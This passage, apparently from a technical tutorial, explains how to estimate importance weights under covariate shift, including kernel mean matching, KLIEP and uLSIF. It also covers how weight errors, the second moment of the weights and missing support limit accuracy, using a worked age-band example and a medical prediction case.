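Kernel mean matching, the method of Huang and colleagues, chooses weights that make the source sample resemble the target sample on average. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and it corresponds to a list of features $\psi(x)$, which may be infinitely long. The method brings the weighted average of $\psi$ over the training inputs as close as possible to its average over the target sample. For a suitably rich kernel, such as the Gaussian, only the true importance weights make the two averages equal when data are unlimited.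 With finite samples, the developer solves a quadratic programme:

$$\min_{w}\;\; \tfrac12\, w^\top K w - \kappa^\top w \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad 0 \le w_i \le w_{\max}, \qquad \Big|\frac{1}{n_{\text{src}}}\sum_i w_i - 1\Big| \le \epsilon,$$

$$K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j), \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{n_{\text{src}}}{n_{\text{tgt}}} \sum_{j} k(x_i, x_j^{\text{tgt}}).$$

Training inputs near many target inputs have a large $\kappa_i$ and tend to get large weights. The $K$ term lowers the weights of training inputs with many other training inputs nearby. The first constraint caps each weight, and the second keeps the average weight close to 1, the average of the true weights over the source. In the three-band example, with a similarity of 1 within a band and 0 between bands, the programme gives the oldest band a total weight of 500, or 25 for each of its 20 volunteers if the weight is split equally.

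Even with the true weights, the two averages differ somewhat in finite samples. Huang and colleagues bound this difference by a constant times $\sqrt{w_{\max}^2/n_{\text{src}} + 1/n_{\text{tgt}}}$. If the largest weight is 25, the 1,000 volunteers give the same bound as $1{,}000/25^2 = 1.6$ examples from an unshifted source.

KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, comes from Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*. It fits a function $\hat w(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, b_\ell(x)$, where the $b_\ell$ are fixed non-negative functions, such as Gaussian bumps. Multiplying $\hat w$ by the source density gives an estimate of the target density. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true target to this estimate is a constant minus the target average of $\log \hat w$, so the developer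 solves

$$\max_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{tgt}}} \sum_j \log \hat w(x_j^{\text{tgt}}) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \frac{1}{n_{\text{src}}} \sum_i \hat w(x_i^{\text{src}}) = 1.$$

Without the constraint, one could raise the objective forever by scaling up $\hat w$.

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, fit the same kind of function by least squares. This looks impossible at first because the true $w$ is unknown, but $w\,p_{\text{src}} = p_{\text{tgt}}$, so

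$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[\hat w^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}[\hat w] + \text{constant}.$$

The developer can estimate both remaining averages from the two samples. Let $\hat H$ be the matrix of source averages of $b_\ell b_{\ell'}$ and $\hat h$ the vector of target averages of $b_\ell$. With a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the coefficients, and no requirement that they be positive, the solution is

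$$\hat\alpha = (\hat H + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\hat h.$$

This version is uLSIF, short for unconstrained least-squares importance fitting. It can produce negative weights, which the developer sets to zero.

With one indicator function per band, $\hat H$ has 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 on its diagonal, and $\hat h$ is (0.20, 0.30, 0.50). Without a penalty, the weights are again 0.29, 1.07 and 25. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ barely changes the first two but cuts the third to $0.50/0.03 = 16.7$, so the oldest band gets 41% of the total weight instead of 50%. The penalty makes the estimates less noisy but shrinks the weights of the rarest inputs most.

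KLIEP also gives the exact weights in this example. The methods differ once they have to generalise between inputs. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori later built a framework for ratio estimation that includes existing methods as special cases.

Kernel mean matching is harder to tune than the other three methods. It returns weights only for the training examples, so the developer cannot score it on held-out inputs, and Kanamori and colleagues found no strong justification for the usual rule for choosing the kernel's width. The other three methods allow cross-validation. Of these, uLSIF takes the least computation, because it only requires solving a system of linear equations and its leave-one-out score can be calculated with a formula. A later section compares the accuracy of kernel mean matching and KLIEP.

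### From wrong weights to a wrong model

Wrong weights matter only if they change the trained model. Cortes and colleagues measure this with distributional stability. Scale the weights so that they sum to 1, and let $h_W$ be the model that results from training with weights $W$. An algorithm is distributionally $\beta$-stable if, for any two sets of weights and every example $z$,

$$\big|\,\text{loss}(h_W, z) - \text{loss}(h_{W'}, z)\,\big| \;\le\; \beta\, d(W, W'),$$

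where $d$ is a distance between the two sets. The target losses of the two models then differ by no more than $\beta\,d(W,W')$ either. For kernel methods with a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ and a Gaussian kernel, and with $d$ as the sum of absolute differences, $\beta$ is at most $L^2/(2\lambda)$. Here $L$ is the most the loss can change when the prediction changes by one unit. Stronger regularisation therefore makes a model less sensitive to bad weights.

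The penalised uLSIF weights above are a distance of 0.19 from the true ones. With $L=1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, using them instead of the true weights can change the loss on any patient by at most 0.94. This bound is too loose to be a useful forecast and is better used as a guide to what makes errors worse.

For weights estimated by counting, Cortes and colleagues show that the gap between training with estimated and with true weights shrinks like $B^2\sqrt{\log m'/n_0}$. Here $B$ is the largest inverse selection probability, true or estimated, $m'$ is the number of distinct training inputs, and $n_0$ is how often the rarest of them appears in the full records. More unlabelled records narrow the gap only slowly, and $B^2$ can be large. For example, it is 62,500 when the sign-up rate is 0.4%.

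Vogel and colleagues' guarantee for weights based on population shares also weakens sharply as a group's share of the source approaches zero. With three groups, the smallest making up 2% of the source, the guarantee requires about 27,400 volunteers to apply at 95% confidence.

In 2008, Cortes and colleagues tested the weights on nine regression datasets. They made selection depend on a random combination of the inputs and trained support vector regression with four kinds of weights. For the counted weights, they grouped examples by the leaves of a decision tree. The table shows the error on five of the datasets divided by the outcome's variance, so always predicting the average would score about 1.

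| Dataset | No weights | True weights | Counted weights | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank32NH | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| California housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| CPU-small | 0.682 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.531 |
| Kin8nm | 0.594 | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.704 |
| Puma8NH | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.903 |

Weights estimated by counting beat no weights on all nine datasets, and on CPU-small and Puma8NH they also beat the true weights. Kernel mean matching improved results on five datasets and worsened them on four. These results overstate the benefit of weighting, because for each dataset the researchers tried ten selection rules and reported the one where the true weights helped most.

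Huang and colleagues had reported in 2006 that kernel mean matching always did better than using no weights across their benchmarks. Their study and that of Cortes and colleagues used different datasets, selection rules and settings. For example, Huang and colleagues barely enforced the second constraint. With 1,000 examples, their setting lets the average weight lie between 0.03 and 1.97, whereas Cortes and colleagues required it to be exactly 1. Neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement, but kernel mean matching is a risky default because it can do harm and is hard to tune.

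### Many inputs

Estimating the ratio gets harder as the number of inputs grows, even if each input shifts only a little. Suppose the source has $d$ independent inputs, each normal with standard deviation 1, and each input's mean is half a standard deviation higher in the target. With samples of equal size, the best possible classifier for telling source from target is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{d}/4)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

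| Number of inputs | Best accuracy | Source examples with a weight above 1 | Median weight in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 79% | 21% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.000004 |

With 100 inputs, 99.4% of the target lies in a region that contains about six of every 1,000 source examples, and these few examples largely determine the estimated ratio there. A flexible classifier may separate the two samples perfectly, which drives its probabilities to 0 and 1 and the estimated weights to 0 and infinity. The bound for kernel mean matching includes the largest weight, which tends to grow with every input that shifts, although the number of inputs does not itself appear in the bound.

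Kimura and Hino describe telescoping density ratio estimation, a remedy from 2020. The developer builds a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the results. In the example with 100 inputs, ten equal steps would bring the best classifier's accuracy down to 60% at each step, so each ratio is much easier to learn. But even with a perfect estimate of the ratio, only six in 1,000 labelled examples come from the region that matters.

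### Ratios with no upper limit

Most theory of ratio estimation assumes that the weights have an upper limit. They often don't. In the normal example above the weight grows without limit, and in the earlier example of fitting a line to a curve, $w(x) = x/(1-x)$ does so near $x=1$. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate such weights by way of the relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

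$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{(1-a)\,p_{\text{src}}(x) + a\,p_{\text{tgt}}(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{a\,w(x) + 1 - a}, \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

This can never exceed $1/a$. The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate $r$ with a kernel method from unlabelled source and target inputs.
2. Truncate the estimate at $D/(aD + 1 - a)$, where the limit $D$ grows with the sample.
3. Convert it back with $\hat w = (1-a)\,\hat r/(1 - a\,\hat r)$, which then lies between 0 and $D$.

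Truncation is necessary because the third step magnifies errors. With $a = 1/2$, a weight of 25 corresponds to $r = 1.92$ and a weight of 50 to $r = 1.96$, so a small error in $r$ can double the weight. Here $r$ is twice the probability that a source-target classifier would give with samples of equal size, so weights computed from that probability are equally sensitive to errors near the top of its range.

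The theorems require $r$ to be smooth enough for the kernel to represent, and the source average of $w^q$ to be finite for some $q > 2$. The error bound for the weights scales as $n^{-c(1-4/q)}$, where $n$ is the size of each unlabelled sample and $c$ depends on the smoothness of $r$, so it shrinks only if $q$ can exceed 4. For shifted normal distributions, the average is finite for every $q$. In the line-fitting example, even the average of $w^2$ is infinite, so the theorems do not apply.

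Liu and colleagues then prove that regression with these weights converges at nearly the best possible rate, given enough unlabelled inputs. When the ratio is as rough as the theorem allows and $w^q$ has a finite average for every $q$, the number of unlabelled inputs should grow as the square of the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, you would need a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution for 1,000 labelled examples.

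The result also assumes that the kernel can represent the true relation between input and label. Weighting usually matters least in that case, though unbounded weights can be an exception. Misspecified models remain an open problem. The evidence for the result is purely theoretical.

### Weighting in a learned latent space

Many inputs that shift are unrelated to the label. Suppose half the patients in each age band own a brand of phone whose users are three times as likely to sign up, and the brand is unrelated to hospital care. In the oldest band, weights based on age and brand are 16.7 for owners and 50 for everyone else. Owners are three quarters of that band's volunteers, so the weights still average 25. Weighting by brand corrects no bias, but it adds noise by making the mean square of the weights a third higher than if everyone had a weight of 25.

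In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to learn which information to keep. They first use labelled source data to train a network that maps each input to a short list of numbers, its latent representation. They then train a source-target classifier on these representations and use the resulting importance weights to train a predictor on the same representations. The true weight in the latent space is the average of the original weights over all source inputs with the same representation.

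The main theorem assumes that the weights have upper and lower limits and that the representation keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. Under further smoothness conditions, an upper bound on the extra target loss shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of latent variables, $d$, instead of the number of original inputs, $p$. If the functions involved have bounded slopes, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ instead of $n^{-1/(2+p)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $p=100$ and $d=2$, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of $2^{102}$ times as much.

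This leaves out the difficulty of finding the representation. A second theorem includes the error from learning it, and one term still shrinks at a rate that depends on $p$. Jiao and colleagues also analyse a case where learning it is easy, because the label depends on only one of the $p$ inputs, though which one is unknown. The chance of choosing the wrong input then falls exponentially with the amount of labelled data.

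If the representation discards information about the label, the bound gains two terms. The first is the extra loss of the best predictor that uses only the representation. The second grows with the average gap between the source and target label probabilities given the representation. These probabilities can differ because covariate shift can hold for the original inputs but fail for the representation.

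In the earlier smoking example, suppose the data record smoking but the representation keeps only age. A predictor trained with perfect latent weights learns the source's 14% risk of needing hospital care. With weights based on both age and smoking, the same age-only predictor would learn the target's 20%. Latent weighting therefore reduces noise but gives less protection. This weaker protection is hard to notice because the representation is trained on source labels, and a variable that matters mainly in the oldest band affects only 2% of the volunteers.

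Jiao and colleagues compared their method with three variants of it on six datasets. The table gives accuracy on the target.

| Dataset | Latent weights | Original weights, latent predictor | No weights, latent predictor | Original weights, no representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (synthetic) | 97.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| Moon (synthetic) | 91.1% | 81.6% | 84.8% | 71.7% |
| Blood | 74.4% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 50.6% |
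| Breast cancer | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Haberman | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Office-Caltech (photos) | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 37.0% |

Latent weighting came first every time, with a large lead on Moon and Blood. Some of the other margins may be only a few correct answers. The breast cancer figures, for example, match 59, 58, 58 and 57 correct out of 64. The experiments also flattened the weights, a step the theorems do not cover.

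The researchers also compared latent weighting with ten other training methods on Office-Caltech. With randomly initialised networks, it beat all ten on each of the four targets when it trained on the other three photo collections. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, it came last on three of the four targets, where ordinary unweighted training beat it by 10 to 17 points. The weights may not be the cause of the poor results, because these experiments compare whole training procedures and nobody has established that the photo collections differ only by covariate shift. But on this evidence, a developer who can start from a good pretrained network has little reason to replace it with this method.

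## Missing support and mass mismatch: how much accuracy is at risk

A developer who knew every importance weight exactly could still end up with a bad model. Mass mismatch makes weighted averages noisy. More source data reduces this noise, at a rate that depends on how uneven the weights are. When support is missing, the error on part of the target remains unknown no matter how much source data the developer collects.

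### The second moment of the weights

The noise depends mainly on the second moment of the weights, which is their average square over the source:

$$M_2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[w(x)^2\big] = \int \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)^2}{p_{\text{src}}(x)}\,dx.$$

It equals 1 if source and target match and grows as they move apart. For the three age bands,

$$M_2 = \frac{0.20^2}{0.70} + \frac{0.30^2}{0.28} + \frac{0.50^2}{0.02} = 0.06 + 0.32 + 12.5 \approx 12.9,$$

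and the oldest band supplies 97% of it. The same number appears in information theory under other names. The variance of the weights, $M_2 - 1$, is the chi-square divergence between target and source, and $\log_2 M_2$ is their Rényi divergence of order 2, here 3.7 bits.

The effective sample size translates this into a number of examples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{M_2}.$$

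*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives this approximation. It holds because the weights average 1 over the source, so their sum is close to $n$ and the sum of their squares is close to $nM_2$. The 1,000 volunteers therefore give about as precise an estimate as 78 equally weighted ones, and 20 of them represent half of the target population. The health service would need about 12,900 volunteers to match the precision of a random sample of 1,000 patients.

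This is a rule of thumb, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that it cannot fully describe how well weighting estimates any particular quantity. Suppose the developer scales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them to estimate the error rates of models A and B from the 1,000 volunteers. The standard error is 5.8 percentage points for model A, the same as from a random sample of 54 patients, and 4.5 points for model B, the same as from a random sample of 70.

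The formula can also overstate the effective sample size when the sample misses a whole group. A sample of 50 volunteers has a 36% chance of including nobody from the oldest band. The remaining weights are then fairly even, so the computed effective sample size is about 34, whereas $n/M_2$ is about 4.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, propose a different yardstick. They show that accurate weighted estimates need a sample of roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source, the target average of $\ln w$. The two yardsticks can differ enormously, as they do for the earlier example in which every input is normal and shifts by half a standard deviation:

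| Number of inputs | Second moment of the weights | $e^{D}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 72 billion | 270,000 |

The second moment of the weights governs the average squared error, which a few very large weights can dominate even if most samples never contain them. Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold is closer to the sample size typically needed, though it is accurate only on a logarithmic scale. With 100 shifted inputs, both imply that importance weighting needs a very large sample.

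### Guarantees for weighted training

In 2010, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed how the second moment limits learning. They assume that the developer knows the true weights and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Let $\hat R_w(h)$ be the weighted average loss of model $h$ on $n$ source examples, and $w_{\max}$ the largest possible weight. If the developer chooses from a finite set of models $H$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in it satisfies

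$$R_{\text{tgt}}(h) \;\le\; \hat R_w(h) + \frac{2\,w_{\max}\ln(|H|/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,M_2\ln(|H|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With models A and B, 1,000 volunteers and 95% confidence, the two extra terms add a margin of 37 percentage points to the weighted error. The margin falls to 3 points with 100,000 volunteers. If source and target matched, it would be 9 points with 1,000 volunteers. The largest weight appears only in the term that shrinks as $1/n$, so the second moment of the weights matters more in large samples. A cruder bound that uses only the largest weight gives a margin of 107 points for a single model and 1,000 volunteers, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

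Weights with no upper limit, which the previous section discussed, can still have a small second moment. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two almost identical normal distributions, with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. The second moment is only 1.0025, so 1,000 examples are worth 997. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite second moment:

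$$R_{\text{tgt}}(h) \;\le\; \hat R_w(h) + 2^{5/4}\sqrt{M_2}\left(\frac{p\ln(2en/p) + \ln(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8},$$

where $p$ is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. Halving this margin takes more than six times as much data, compared with four times for the usual square-root rate. The constants are also poor. Even with $p=1$ and a second moment of 12.9, a margin of 10 points takes about 3 million examples.

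They also prove a lower bound: under mild conditions, the weighted loss of some model in the class is wrong by at least $\sqrt{(M_2-1)/(4n)}$ with at least some small fixed probability. For the 1,000 volunteers, that is 5.4 points. So the dependence on the second moment is not just an artefact of the upper bound's proof. But the argument relies on a model that is wrong about every input. Its weighted loss is the average weight, so scaling the weights to average exactly 1 would remove that particular error.

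### When the source is narrower than the target

Normal distributions show how suddenly the second moment can become infinite. Let both have mean 0, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ in the source and $\sigma_t$ in the target. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
M_2 &= \int \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)^2}{p_{\text{src}}(x)}\,dx
= \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_t^2}\int \exp\!\left[-x^2\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\right]dx \\
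&= \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_t\sqrt{2\sigma_s^2-\sigma_t^2}} \qquad \text{if } \sigma_s^2 > \tfrac12\sigma_t^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The integral converges only if the bracket multiplying $-x^2$ is positive, so the source variance must exceed half the target variance. Otherwise the second moment is infinite.

| Source standard deviation ÷ target's | Second moment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |
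| 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 0.71 | 5.6 |
| 0.707 or less | Infinite |

When the source is twice as wide as the target, weighting reduces the effective sample size by a third. If the source is only half as wide, the second moment of the weights is infinite, and so is the margin in the bound above. Weighted averages still converge to the right answer in that case, but their error no longer shrinks at the usual rate.

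Cortes and colleagues illustrated this with a two-dimensional classification task in which source and target were both mixtures of two normal distributions. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, weighted training learned fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples, and varied a lot between runs. They explain the failure using a larger mismatch, where the standard deviation is 1 for the source and 10 for the target. The most extreme of $n$ source examples then gets a weight of order $n^{0.99}$, so a few examples can determine which model is selected.

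### The transfer exponent

An infinite second moment is a problem for weighting, but other methods may still learn from the source. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, ask how much any method could learn. They compare how much probability the source and target give to small neighbourhoods. Let $B(x,r)$ be the set of inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, with distances scaled so that the whole input space has diameter 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some constant $C>0$ satisfies

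$$P_{\text{src}}\big(B(x,r)\big) \;\ge\; C\, r^{\gamma}\, P_{\text{tgt}}\big(B(x,r)\big)$$

for every $r$ and essentially every target input $x$. If the weights have an upper limit, $\gamma$ is 0. If the target is uniform on an interval around 0 and the source density falls to zero there like $|x|^\gamma$, the exponent is that $\gamma$. It is infinite under missing support, and also when the source density vanishes faster than any power of the distance.

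In the earlier example of fitting a line to a curve, the source density was $2(1-x)$ and the target density was $2x$. Within $r$ of the endpoint $x=1$, the source has probability $r^2$ and the target has probability $2r - r^2$. For small $r$, the ratio of source to target probability shrinks in proportion to $r$, so $\gamma$ is 1, even though the second moment of the importance weights is infinite.

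Kpotufe and Martinet then find the best possible error rate for classification with two labels, assuming covariate shift and a label probability that changes smoothly with the input. In a simple case, with one input, a label probability of bounded slope and a target spread fairly evenly over its range, $n$ source labels are worth about $n^{3/(3+\gamma)}$ target labels, ignoring constants:

| Transfer exponent | What a million source labels are worth, in target labels |
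|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 32 |
| Infinite | 1 |

So if $\gamma$ is 3, a few thousand target labels would help more than another million from the source. The developer seldom knows $\gamma$, but Kpotufe and Martinet give a procedure that achieves nearly the same rate without it. Roughly, the developer labels a target example only if too few of the examples nearest to it are already labeled.

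No algorithm can beat this rate, even one that knows both input distributions exactly, so more unlabelled data or better weights don't help. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the $k$ closest labelled examples, achieves the rate without importance weights if $k$ is well chosen. This fits the earlier finding that weighting matters less for flexible methods.

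### Deleting the oldest band

Now suppose that nobody in the oldest band signed up. If $q$ is the share of the target outside the source's support, the target loss splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{tgt}}(h) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]}_{\text{the source data can estimate this}} + \;\; q \times \underbrace{(\text{average loss outside the support})}_{\text{anywhere from 0 to 1}}.$$

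For model A, the first part is the 4% calculated in the first section. The oldest band makes up half of the target, so it can add between 0 and 50 points, and the target error could be anywhere from 4% to 54%. For model B, the range is 7.5% to 57.5%. Adding more young volunteers, however many, would not narrow either range.

The effective sample size does not detect missing support. When the oldest band is missing from the sample, the remaining weights are 0.28 and 1.05, and the effective sample size of 1,000 volunteers rises from 78 to 674, even though the selection bias can no longer be corrected.

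A developer with unlabelled target inputs can narrow the possible difference between two models' error rates, though not the range for either error rate alone. When the label is yes or no and two models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose models A and B disagree about 30% of the oldest patients. Their error rates in that band then differ by at most 30 points, which contributes at most 15 points to the overall difference. Model A's advantage on the younger bands contributes 3.5 points, so overall it is between 18.5 points better and 11.5 points worse than model B.

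To narrow the range for a single model, the developer has to assume something about the missing region. Model A's error doubles from 5% in the youngest band to 10% in the middle one, so the developer might reasonably assume that it doubles again to 20% in the oldest, which would make the overall error 14%. The true figures are 40% and 24%, but the developer cannot discover the mistake from data on younger patients. A later section discusses refusing to predict for patients in the missing region.

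*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the source's label probabilities are arbitrary at inputs the source never produces. Any labels in the oldest band are therefore consistent with the covariate shift assumption that source and target have the same label probabilities given the inputs, and the average change in those probabilities over the target has no definite value.

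### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this gap into theorems about every possible algorithm. The algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They consider three assumptions that might make learning possible:

1. Source and target inputs are similar. For any two models in the class, the region where they disagree has nearly the same probability in both distributions.
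2. Some model in the class has a low error on both source and target.
3. Covariate shift holds.

Earlier work had shown that the first two conditions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If either is missing, then for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

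In a simple example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source uses the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target uses the even-numbered points, all with label 1. Any threshold on the line has nearly the same fraction of source and target points below it. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets, so none changes label. A model trained on the source is wrong about almost the whole target.

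Another pair of examples shows how this affects weighting. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Each available model predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

| Training method | Threshold chosen | Target error if target labels are 1 | Target error if target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
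| Unweighted | 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Weighted | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Unweighted training picks 0.7 because that choice misclassifies only a tenth of the source. Weighted training ignores everything below 0.9. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both columns, so no algorithm can determine which case applies.

The last column violates covariate shift because the source labels above 0.9 are 1, so weighting fails there, as expected. In the proof, the points above 0.9 instead alternate between the source (odd points) and the target (even points), so covariate shift holds in both cases. In each case, some threshold does well on both distributions. Whatever an algorithm predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

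Labels that could flip between neighbouring points are an unnatural worst case. If the label probability changes smoothly, the odd-numbered points provide a lot of information about the even-numbered ones. Kpotufe and Martinet report that their rates still hold when the supports don't overlap, if one adds a term for how far the smoothness fails to bridge the gap. The theorems therefore show that learning across a gap requires an assumption beyond covariate shift, such as smoothness.

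Full support does not solve the developer's problem in practice either. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples would not change if every missing point had a very small source probability. If the oldest band made up one in a million of the source, a sample of 1,000 volunteers would almost certainly include nobody from it, and the second moment of the weights would be about 250,000. Missing support and mass mismatch differ in practice only once the sample is large enough to reach the rare region.

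Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, reach a similar conclusion under much more favourable conditions. Even when a small class contains a model that fits the target perfectly, and source and target are closely related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to obtain. Kpotufe and Martinet find that unlabelled data do not improve the rate, but they assume a smooth label probability rather than a small class containing a perfect model.

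### Overlap with many inputs

Recording more variables can make the covariate shift assumption more plausible, but it also makes source and target easier to tell apart. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) works out how severe this conflict is. The paper's two groups are treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to source and target.

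Take any function $g$ of the inputs. Because the weights average 1 over the source,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[g]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[(w-1)(g - \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[g])\big]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{M_2-1}\;\times\;\text{sd}_{\text{src}}(g),$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose there are $p$ uncorrelated inputs with standard deviation 1, and each has a mean that is $\delta$ higher in the target. Choosing $g$ as the sum of the inputs gives $M_2 \ge 1 + p\,\delta^2$. With 100 inputs that each shift by half a standard deviation, the second moment is at least 26 whatever the shape of the distributions. For normal distributions it is the 72 billion in the table above.

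Many methods for estimating treatment effects assume strict overlap, which here means that every weight lies between $1/c$ and $c$. This caps $M_2 - 1$ at $(c-1)^2/c$. If $c$ is 9, the average shift across $p$ uncorrelated inputs can be at most $2.67/\sqrt{p}$ standard deviations. This limit is 0.84 with 10 inputs, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. With more than 28 inputs, they cannot all shift by half a standard deviation.

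A common response is trimming, which discards cases that a classifier can assign to one group with near certainty. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can discard nearly all the data. In the example with 100 normal inputs, where the best source-target classifier is right 99.4% of the time, keeping only cases whose probability of coming from the target is between 10% and 90% leaves at most 6% of the pooled data. Trimming also changes what is being estimated, because the remaining cases no longer represent the target population.

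The conflict is milder if the inputs are strongly correlated, since 100 inputs may then carry little more information than two or three. It disappears if selection depends on only a few inputs, because overlap in those few is enough for overlap in all of them. The three-band example relies on this, since age alone drives selection. A developer who makes the same assumption has to identify correctly which inputs affect selection.

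### An upper bound for medical prediction models

Developers often know how a few variables are distributed in the target population and little else. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues, whose work on medical models came up in the first section, proposed an upper bound on the target loss for this situation. Let $a$ stand for the selection variables that the developer has for a sample of the target population, such as age and income. Let $b$ stand for other selection variables, such as employment status, whose joint distribution with $a$ in the target is unknown. If $a$ and $b$ together account for all the selection, and there is no missing support, then

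$$R_{\text{tgt}}(h) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(a)}{p_{\text{src}}(a)} \times \frac{\max_{b}\, p_{\text{src}}(x,y \mid a,b)}{p_{\text{src}}(x,y \mid a)} \times \ell(h(x),y)\right].$$

The first factor is the ordinary importance weight for $a$. The second allows for the worst possible mix of $b$. Suppose that within one age band a model is wrong about 10% of employed people and 30% of unemployed people, and 80% of the volunteers are employed. The error among volunteers is 14%, but the error in the target would be 30% if everyone there were unemployed. The bound is at least 30%, and it can be higher because the formula uses the worst value of $b$ separately for each combination of input and label.

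The developer also has to work out which variables belong in $b$. Liu and colleagues fit a model of selection whose weights make the source's averages or variances match published figures for the target, and keep the variables that clearly contribute.

The bound was tested on All of Us, a US research programme that collects health data from volunteers. The test took 255,612 participants as the target population, simulated biased selection from it, and predicted health outcomes drawn from a list of 19. Allowing for a small tolerance, the bound was at or above the true loss in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the best alternative, weighting on the known selection variables alone. The bound exceeded the true loss by 0.06 in log loss on average, and by no more than 0.17 in 95% of cases. For comparison, always predicting a 50% chance gives a log loss of 0.69.

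The 82% is not quite a fair comparison because the alternatives estimate the target loss instead of bounding it, so even a good one would fall below the true loss about half the time. Three of the four did so on synthetic data, where the new bound held in 90% of cases. The alternatives were also closer to the true loss on average, typically 0.01 too low on All of Us. The case for the bound is that underestimating a medical model's error is usually worse than overestimating it.

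Liu and colleagues also tested their bound on a real selection effect. They trained models on MIMIC-IV, which holds records of more than 200,000 emergency patients from a single US hospital, and used All of Us as the target. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where they could check the result, the bound was close to the true loss and much better than the alternatives. Two outcomes provide little evidence, though, and All of Us is itself a volunteer sample. For deaths in hospital, the bound predicted a loss of accuracy that nobody could check.

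The bound assumes no missing support, so it can be too low when the source leaves out part of the target. To look for gaps, Liu and colleagues suggest computing the design effect (the sample size divided by the effective sample size) of the weights that match the target's averages. They suggest that a cautious user should want it well below 10. It is 12.9 in the full three-band example.

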